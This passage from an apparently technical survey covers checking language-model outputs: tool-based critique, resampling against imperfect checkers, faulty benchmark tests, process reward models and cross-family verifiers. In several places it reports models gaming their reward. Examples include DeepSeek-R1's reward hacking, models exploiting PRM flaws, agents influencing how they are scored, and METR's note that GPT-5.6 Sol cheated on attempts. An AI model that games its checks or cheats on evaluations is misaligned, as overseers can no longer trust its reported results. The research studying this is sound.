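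The researchers used Google search as the tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The interpreter ran the model's program and returned the result or an error message. To make text less offensive, they used Perspective, a service that scores toxicity. They also ran each loop without the tool, so that the model had to rely on its own evidence. The table gives ChatGPT's results in percent.

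| Task | First answer | Critique without tool | Critique with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, ambiguous factual questions | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA, questions about Wikipedia articles | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Grade-school word problems | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP, short arithmetic problems | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP, problems about tables | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
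| Chance of a toxic text among 25 (lower is better) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

Gou and colleagues stress the importance of external feedback, and their results on factual questions support this. Search added 6.8 points on AmbigNQ and 7.2 on HotpotQA beyond what the model gained without it. The paper partly addresses Kamoi and colleagues' objection to searching only during revision by including a baseline that searches before answering. This baseline scored lower on all three sets (52.0%, 63.7% and 39.1%), but it wasn't strong, since on TriviaQA it did worse than ChatGPT without any search.

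In mathematics, the interpreter contributed only 1 to 2 points, and most of ChatGPT's gain came from revision without it. This is probably because running a program does not show whether its output is correct. An error message proves that something is wrong, but a program can return 36 without an error when the correct answer is 48. A unit test is more informative because it includes the expected value.

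The toxicity result is the most dramatic, but Perspective both guided the revisions and scored the final texts. The result shows that the loop can lower a Perspective score, not necessarily that it makes the text less offensive.

CRITIC also provides evidence on whether the content of a critique matters. It compared two methods that both used the known answers. One revised only the wrong answers, using search-based critiques, and the other generated new answers from scratch and kept the best. Across the three sets of factual questions, the method with critiques scored an average of 3.3 points higher for ChatGPT and 4.5 points higher for an older OpenAI model. A search-based critique can contain a fact that the model doesn't know and that resampling is unlikely to find.

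Even expected values don't guarantee a large gain from repair, as Moghe and Chin found with their grid puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of repair ran from a loss of 0.25 points to a gain of 2. But their design limited what repair could achieve, because each program got one repair attempt, and only if it had already passed at least half the examples.

### Resampling with an imperfect checker

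Every answer that a sound verifier accepts meets the specification, so more attempts can improve the results, and their only drawback is the extra time and money. But if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts can make the results worse.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a share a of a model's answers to a problem are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

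a / [a + 0.05(1 − a)]

When 20% of the answers are right, this gives 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or 83%. When only 1% are right, it gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%. The checker is the same in both cases, but on the harder problem so many answers are wrong that the few it accepts outnumber the right ones.

When a loop samples until the checker accepts an answer, the same formula gives the chance that this answer is right. The formula doesn't include the number of tries allowed, so allowing more tries raises the chance that the loop returns an answer but not the chance that the answer is right.

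On a mixture of problems, accepted answers get worse as the number of tries increases. Suppose half the problems are of the 20% kind and half are of the 1% kind.

| Tries allowed | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85.0% | 70% |
| 7 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 39.9% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% | 50% |

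The easier problems get an accepted answer within a few tries. Most of the problems left after that are hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is usually wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is seven tries, and allowing unlimited tries removes almost all of the benefit.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in real programming tasks, using the HumanEval and MBPP problems from the Reflexion experiments. The original unit tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

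The weaker a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were right was lower than GPT-4o's first-try success rate, so they couldn't match GPT-4o by resampling against those tests, however many programs they wrote. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. At higher penalties it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model.

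Many of the wrong programs had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so the ceiling depends on both the model and the tests, and better tests would raise it. For the Code Llama and Command families, wrong acceptances increased slowly with the number of tries, so the best limit on tries was much higher than for other models. The researchers couldn't explain why.

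The models in this study are old, but the calculation applies to any model. With a better model, *a* is higher on each problem, which raises the share of accepted answers that are right. People then tend to give the model harder problems, which lowers that share.

The results also explain why resampling helped Stechly and colleagues so much. If all their graphs had been equally hard, 15 tries with a 16% chance of success each would have solved 93% of them, but GPT-4 solved only 40%. Most of the graphs were therefore very hard for it, and a checker that accepts some wrong answers does the most damage on such problems. Their verifier was sound, so it accepted no wrong answers on those graphs, and the only loss was some wasted tries.

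Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, and in their experiments these never rejected a correct program. Tests written by the model itself, like those in Reflexion, have the added problem of sometimes rejecting correct programs.

### Faulty tests in benchmarks

Tests written by people can also reject correct answers. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, in August 2024 to fix flaws in an earlier benchmark, and developers routinely reported scores on it for a time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because the auditors selected issues that models failed. But even if the tests for all the other issues were sound,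 about 82 of the 500, or one in six, had faulty tests.

The audit also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, which suggests that the models had seen these fixes in training. The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one of several good fixes, a model that remembers the original passes while a model that works out a different one fails, so a higher score may reflect a better memory of the benchmark.

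OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark in a similar way, using models' attempts and records of their failures to find tasks with likely faults.

Audits of this kind become more important as scores rise. If, hypothetically, 10% of the tasks in a benchmark have tests that reject every good solution, those tasks account for 13% of the failures at a pass rate of 23.3% and about half at 80.3%. At the higher rate, a developer who studies the failures to learn what the model can't do will often be looking at failures caused by faulty tests.

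Some wrong solutions pass because they fit the test instead of the task. This can happen by accident, as with the program that turned decimals into whole numbers. It becomes more likely when a developer trains a model on test results, because training reinforces whatever passes, including shortcuts that the test's author didn't foresee. An agent that can run commands may also be able to discover or influence how its work is scored. A pass is then hard to interpret, and evaluators have to decide how to count it. METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, reported in June 2026 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust.

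A practical safeguard is to use separate tests for choosing an answer and for evaluating the system. Stroebl and colleagues could count the wrong programs that passed the original tests only because they had a second, larger set. If they had used the original tests for both purposes, every program that passed would have counted as right, and more resampling would always have looked like an improvement.

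## Process reward models: scoring each step of a solution

A check of the final answer can accept a solution with faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model they had rewarded only for right answers. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12.

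An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on whole solutions, and this solution would count as a success. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score individual steps and should give the second step a low score. Either model can score a solution without a test or an answer key. But the score is only a prediction of the label that a person, a program or another model would have given, so its grounding comes from those labels.

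### What each model learns to predict

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of model gave a score after every step. Their training targets for the mask solution would be as follows.

| Step | ORM target | PRM target |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 1 | 1 |
| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0 |

The ORM's target is whether the final answer matches the answer key, so it is the same at every step. The PRM's target is whether all the steps so far are correct, so it stays at 0 after the first mistake. If y is the target for a step and r is the model's score, between 0 and 1, training reduces the loss

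−Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 for the second step adds 2.30 to the PRM's loss but only 0.11 to the ORM's.

Developers can train a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps, using only data on outcomes. Some of the best-known PRMs were trained this way, so the name doesn't indicate where the labels came from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore separates the kind of supervision from the kind of model.

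### From answer keys to step labels

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems used in many of the experiments on self-correction. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a version of GPT-3, labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, this verifier chose the solution it rated highest out of 100. This improved results about as much as making the original model 30 times bigger.

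Cobbe and colleagues' verifier made a prediction after every token. A version that judged only the complete solution learned faster at first but did worse in the end. They suggest that the extra predictions led the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answers.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind then tested whether human labels on steps would work better. They sampled 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a 70-billion-parameter model and used different methods to choose among them.

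| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two reward models were nearly tied. The figures for wrong steps are imprecise because the two human raters often disagreed. The ORM's figure is 0.6% counting only errors both raters saw, and 8.3% counting errors either rater saw.

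One explanation for the tie is that the ORM had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, though they caution that this may be true only in mathematics. Another reason is that the researchers had only 1,560 annotated solutions, so they had to start the PRM from the ORM's parameters instead of training it separately.

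OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human labellers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be technically valid but misleading or a poor suggestion.

For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. This kept the work close to that of judging whole solutions, since a labeller without an answer key has to find the first mistake to show that a solution is wrong. Stopping there also limited the advantage of step labels over outcome labels. Both indicate whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one.

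To make the labels more useful, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions to label that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a simulation of the experiment, choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as much data. The published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The PRM's choices were right 78.2% of the time. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

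This comparison had its own flaw, because the ORM's training set was about ten times larger and contained a different mix of solutions. In a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small models on the same solutions, with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier tie on GSM8K to the small number of step labels in the GSM8K study.

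The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent exams that the models couldn't have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the calculus exam, the ORM scored 68.9%, below the majority vote's 80.0%, while the PRM scored 86.7%.

### Combining the step scores

To choose among solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of solution A the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.90, and gives every step of solution B 0.80.

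| Rule | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The two solutions have almost equal products, but B has a much higher minimum. A has the higher mean and the higher last-step score. Whether A's weak fourth step matters therefore depends on the rule used.

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores because it can be read as the probability that every step is correct, provided each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product also penalises long solutions. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36. The minimum avoids this, but a solution whose lowest step score is 0.40 gets 0.40 whether one step or five scored that low.

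In their own test, the rule for combining step scores hardly mattered. Using the product or the minimum, and counting neutral steps as either right or wrong, gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%. For agents that analyse data, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes the sum and the mean as the typical choices, though with either one, several routine steps can make up for a bad one.

A program can also combine scores with voting by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer. This made no noticeable difference for Lightman and colleagues.

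### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, particularly for problems that few people can solve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model called the completer finish it N times, and compared the answers with the known right one. If c of the N continuations end in the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

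hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = c / N

With eight continuations per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators. The resulting PRM then chose among 256 solutions from a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B for each of 500 MATH problems. Its choice was correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for a majority vote.

A rollout measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is correct. In the mask example, almost any continuation after "6 × 2 = 12" will end in 12, so rollouts would label the "2 days in a day" step as correct. On hard problems, a correct step can instead get a label of 0 because the completer isn't good enough to finish the solution.

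The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If each continuation from a step succeeds with probability p, the chance of a positive hard label is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1 and N = 8, the chance that at least one continuation reaches the right answer is 57%. This applies both to a correct step that the completer can rarely finish from and to a wrong step that it occasionally repairs. Raising N to 32 increases the chance to 97%, so the correct step will very probably be labelled correct, but so will the wrong one. Math-Shepherd found signs of this in 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives.

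Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, make the same distinction in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that rollouts train a value model, which predicts future success, instead of a model that judges the current step. This affects how the scores should be combined. The value after the last step already reflects the whole solution, so multiplying it by the earlier values counts the same evidence repeatedly. In their tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model.

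### Locating the first mistake

Best-of-n tests measure how often a PRM picks a solution with the right answer, but not whether it found the mistakes in the others. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly with 3,400 solutions from 12 Qwen and Llama models. The verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. Later steps don't count because it is debatable whether they are correct. If one step wrongly concludes that x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not lead to the right answer.

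Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the mistakes using the reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. The remaining mistakes are therefore probably clearer than mistakes in general.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes:

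F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that approves everything gets an F1 of 0 because it finds no mistakes. One PRM trained on rollout labels passed 95.0% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems but located only 4.0% of the mistakes, for an F1 of 7.7.

Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to compare sources of labels, training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source. They also used every PRM to choose among eight solutions to each question in seven question sets.

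| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A larger model's verdict on each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at locating mistakes and used the least data. On mathematics olympiad problems, the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels flagged a mistake in 58.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 12.7% for the PRM trained on human labels. One would expect this if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from correct steps.

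The order was different in the best-of-8 test, where the team's rollout labels gave the best result, though all four PRMs did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions like the one in the mask example, which reach the right final answer despite a wrong step. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A best-of-n test that checks only the final answer rewards a PRM for accepting these solutions and may penalise one that correctly rejects them.

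Developers who tune PRMs on best-of-n can therefore end up with something close to an outcome reward model (ORM). Several open PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

To remedy this, the Qwen team kept a training solution only if the labels from rollouts and from a judge model agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. PRMs trained on this filtered data did about as well on ProcessBench as PRMs trained on all the data with the judge's labels. The team's final PRMs, trained on a larger collection, reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

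The larger one also raised the best-of-8 score to 69.3, compared with 66.2 for the vote and 74.7 for a perfect choice. But an ORM of the same size scored 68.9, even though its F1 on ProcessBench was only 38.9. Step scores may therefore add very little for someone who only wants a right final answer. They are much more useful for finding and repairing a mistake, or for showing a student a sound explanation.

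### Transfer to other problems and models

Zheng and colleagues found that the PRMs available in 2024 usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 21.0 on the Omni-MATH part. OpenAI's o1-mini, a prompted general-purpose model, averaged 87.9 across ProcessBench and beat every PRM in the comparison.

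Newer studies still find that training labels limit these models. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on rollout labels averaged only 27.7 on ProcessBench, though one trained on the paper's own automatic labels scored higher. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels. The paper's method outperformed a PRM trained on step labels in the same set-up, but the Qwen team's PRM, which had far more step supervision, was the strongest overall.

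A PRM can also fail when paired with a different generator. Math-Shepherd found that a large PRM was very helpful in choosing among a small model's solutions, but a small PRM choosing among a large model's solutions did worse than a majority vote. Cobbe and colleagues had found earlier that small verifiers could work well with large generators, and suspected that the verifiers relied on coarse signs of quality. Such signs could easily stop working when the generator's style or typical mistakes change.

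The Math-Shepherd researchers also found that their rollout labels gave better best-of-n results on MATH than PRM800K. They point out that GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while their test used open models, and that their data set was four times larger. Their result is compatible with that of the Qwen team, because rollout labels also had a small advantage in the Qwen team's best-of-8 test.

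Other benchmarks cover more kinds of error and more subjects. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, which labels each step with a type of error, including needless repetition and faulty logic. A language model inserted the errors and people checked them, so they may differ from the mistakes models make on their own. The same survey describes MR-Ben, which covers seven areas, including medicine, chemistry and code. VisualProcessBench covers problems with images and has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 human step labels, according to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026).

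### Verifiers that reason before they score

The PRMs discussed so far read a solution and output numbers directly. A generative PRM first writes out a check of the step and then gives its verdict, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls "think" and "judge". A program can still get a numerical score from it by reading the probability of a word such as "correct", as *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) explains. For the mask solution, the written check might point out that a day can't contain two days, while an ordinary PRM could only give the step a low number.

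*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which writes a long chain of thought about the whole solution. It was trained on 8,000 step labels, but on ProcessBench it scored up to 8 points higher than ordinary PRMs trained on about 100 times as many. One plausible reason is that the underlying model could already reason about mathematics, so it needed labels mainly to learn the task and the format. ThinkPRM also improved when it wrote longer checks, and it gained more from the extra length than a prompted judge did.

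*GenPRM* (2025) adds code to the written reasoning. Before scoring a step, the verifier writes and runs a program to check it. This provides an external signal for calculations, but like any self-written test, the program checks only the verifier's interpretation of the step.

Both methods take more computation than an ordinary PRM, which can score all the steps in one pass. A system that samples 64 solutions has to write 64 checks, and it could have used some of that computation to sample more solutions. The GenPRM paper lists the extra computation and the focus on mathematics as the method's main limitations. A written check gives a person something to inspect, but like any other chain of thought, it may not be what produced the score.

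### What the labels are based on

Whatever its format, a PRM learns to judge steps only from its training labels, and different labels measure different things. ORM labels are based on an answer key, as are rollout labels, though less directly. PRM800K's labels came from human judgement, which is also fallible. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test.

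Some newer PRMs get their labels from programs. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates them from planning problems, where the rules determine whether each action is possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work by Kamoi and colleagues that uses formal verification tools to train step verifiers. Such labels can be exact, but they exist only for tasks with formal rules, so it is unclear whether a PRM trained on them will work on ordinary text.

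At the other extreme, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without step labels or answer keys. The paper describes this as distilling a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions into a separate model. The separate model may judge more consistently or with less compute. But if the original model systematically overlooks a kind of mistake, the training includes no outside evidence that could correct the oversight.

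Even when trained on good labels, a PRM can score a step differently from how a human would label it. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted 30 possible outcomes and five ways to exchange the same colour, giving 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received, so the right answer is 10/30, or 1/3. A human labeller should mark the counting step as negative, but the PRM accepted it.

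### Searching for high scores

Cobbe and colleagues saw the effect of this gap between label and score when their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose from larger sets of solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. They concluded that the benefit of further search was smaller than the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is over-optimisation, where raising a learned score further stops improving what it was meant to predict.

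A better verifier can choose among more candidate solutions without losing accuracy. On the easiest MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as their outcome reward model (ORM) chose among more solutions, up to 1,860, but did not fall with their process reward model (PRM). Math-Shepherd reports that adding candidates lowered accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and raised it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

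One possible defence is to lower a score when the PRM has little basis for it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to predict both a score μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the score is reliable. It then uses

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

s = μ − 0.5σ

Suppose two steps both have μ = 0.8, but κ is 63 for one and 3 for the other. Their adjusted scores are 0.775 and 0.70, so the step with the more reliable estimate ranks higher. But the PRM also learns κ from data, so a search could still find steps where the PRM is confident but wrong.

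Training optimizes against the score more strongly than search does, because it changes the generator itself. Math-Shepherd trained Mistral-7B using reinforcement learning with a reward after each step. The model's accuracy on a single try rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM's reward at the end of the solution instead, accuracy rose less, to 81.8% and 31.3%.

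But the same kind of PRM was less useful for choosing among the model's solutions after the training. Before it, the PRM's choices on MATH were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, its choices were right 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the vote. The researchers think the PRM had become too weak for the improved model. Over-optimisation could also have contributed, since the training favoured whatever the PRM scored highly, even when the score was wrong.

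### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, gives the reasons. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and intermediate steps are hard to check. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires extra machinery to keep retraining the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the lab's own experience of reward hacking, in which optimising a reward model for helpfulness could lower performance on complex reasoning tasks.

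Steps are hard to define even in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put line breaks after every short remark while others wrote long paragraphs, so the researchers had another language model divide the solutions again before annotation. Steps are even harder to identify in a free-flowing chain of thought, where a model tries an approach, writes "wait" and starts again. It is also unclear whether an abandoned wrong attempt counts as a mistake.

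Judging steps has become easier since then, at least on benchmarks. The Qwen team's PRMs and ThinkPRM, released around the same time as DeepSeek-R1 or shortly after, scored far higher than the PRMs of 2024. But these results are on mathematics, while DeepSeek's objection was about reasoning in general.

Later papers mostly agree with DeepSeek about reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can exploit flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better, and proposes using a verifier to gate the step rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects more generally that a PRM reintroduces, for each step, the weaknesses that developers avoid by checking final answers with a program. It replaces predicted scores with programmed checks, such as whether an operation's output has the declared type. A type check would not catch the error in the mask solution,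 because the wrong sentence still produces a number.

"Inevitably" is probably too strong, since the model trained in Math-Shepherd did improve on final answers, which were marked without the PRM. But Math-Shepherd trained only 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about larger models or reasoning in general.

A model trained without step rewards can reach right answers through wrong steps. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model with final answers as the only reward, 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step, even with an ORM choosing among its solutions. When the ORM also supplied the training reward, the figure fell to 5.5%. Both estimates have wide error ranges, but the drop is consistent with the finding that their ORM had learned to judge steps. A developer therefore has to choose between a reward that doesn't depend on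 the reasoning and one that the model may learn to exploit.

### Step rewards for agents

Steps are easier to define for agents, because their work already consists of separate actions. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* treats the agent's reasoning, the action that follows and its result as one step. It is harder to determine whether a step is correct. In the household task with the desk lamp, opening an empty drawer isn't a mistake in the way that bad arithmetic is, because the drawer may have been a sensible place to look.

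*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers therefore have to estimate the quality of an action from what eventually happens. This makes the Qwen team's complaint that rollouts measure value instead of correctness somewhat weaker, because the chance of still finishing the task is much of what the developer wants to know. But the estimates are noisier, because an agent deals with users and software, and the same action can lead to different results. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that PRMs for mathematics, in contrast, assume that the model is just continuing a text.

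Developers have tried several sources for these rewards. According to *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), Web-Shepherd learns from annotated records of web browsing, and AgentPRM scores each step by its promise and its progress towards the goal. GiGPO needs no reward model. It compares the outcomes of runs that passed through an identical state. If two shopping agents reach the same search page and only the one that opens the second product completes the order, that click gets the credit. The paper's own method takes step scores from a general-purpose decision model, with no extra training, and adds them to the outcome reward.

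*FaithMed* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions by searching the literature, scores steps against a rubric whose criteria depend on the action. A search is scored on acquiring evidence, and the step after a search returns results is also scored on appraising and applying them. Training favours steps that score higher than others taken in a similar situation. This can reward an agent for using evidence properly even when its answer is wrong, but the reward is only as reliable as the rubric judgements.

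*GPRM* (2026) uses Agent Error Bench to measure errors in scoring agents' steps. Verifiers must find the earliest critical error in records from ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. In a harder version, they must also identify which part of the agent was responsible.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports results for a PRM that scores the steps in writing software tests. On steps that people had checked, the PRM was 77.1% accurate, with a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 78.6%. If "correct" is the positive class, these figures imply that it rejected about 21% of the correct steps and accepted about 25% of the wrong ones. If errors were independent across steps, the PRM would accept every step of a flawless ten-step run only 9% of the time.

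## Other models and people as the outside check

No program can validate a legal memo or a research paper, and few developers have enough expert labels to train a reward model to judge them. Developers usually have another general-purpose model, a person, or both check the work. A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

### The value of a second judge

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of wrong answers, and a program rejects an answer if either judge rejects it. If their misses are independent, both miss the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same ones, 20% of wrong answers still get through and the second judge adds nothing. For two judges with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share of wrong answers that gets past both is

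m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 12% of errors get past both. The second judge catches 40% of the errors the first one missed, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

Requiring both judges to accept an answer also means rejecting more right answers. If each judge independently rejects 10% of right answers, the pair rejects 19%. A developer therefore has to measure how often the pair accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, using answers that someone has already marked.

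### Verification within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and knowledge. ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Beyond Solving*. A solver model answered each question, then a verifier reasoned about the answer and labelled it "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier was the same model, a larger or smaller model from the same family (such as Qwen3), or a model from a different family.

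The researchers measured the benefit as verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. The generation-verification gap, in its simplest form, is the same difference.

Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers, somewhat larger for answers from the same model family and largest for answers from other families. The main reason was false acceptance, in which a verifier accepts a wrong answer as correct. Models that solved the questions better accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers.

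Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or reasoning model, widened the difference. It made the Qwen models much better solvers and reduced their false rejections. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers, so they gained less from verifying themselves and more from verifying other model families. One explanation, as with revision, is that reasoning models already check their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

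Part of this trend would appear even without bias, because a model that has improved makes fewer mistakes of its own to catch but still checks the mistakes of weaker solvers from other families. The higher false acceptance rate is better evidence of bias, although a strong solver's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

Verifier gain can also overstate the benefit because it pools the answers to all questions. Suppose a solver gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of each. A verifier accepts every answer to an easy question and one in five answers to a hard one, whether right or wrong. Its verifier gain is 27 points, but resampling until it accepts an answer would leave accuracy at 50%. However, Lu and colleagues compared the measure with real resampling for 144 pairs of models and found that it predicted the improvements well. The ranking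 of the pairs is therefore more reliable than the size of any gain.

The families were not fully separate either. At these sizes, the DeepSeek models are almost certainly the distilled ones, which DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama. Verifiers unrelated to the models they check might do better than the cross-family average.

The benefit also varied by task, with larger gains on mathematics, sudoku and satisfiability puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it.

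### How often models make the same mistake

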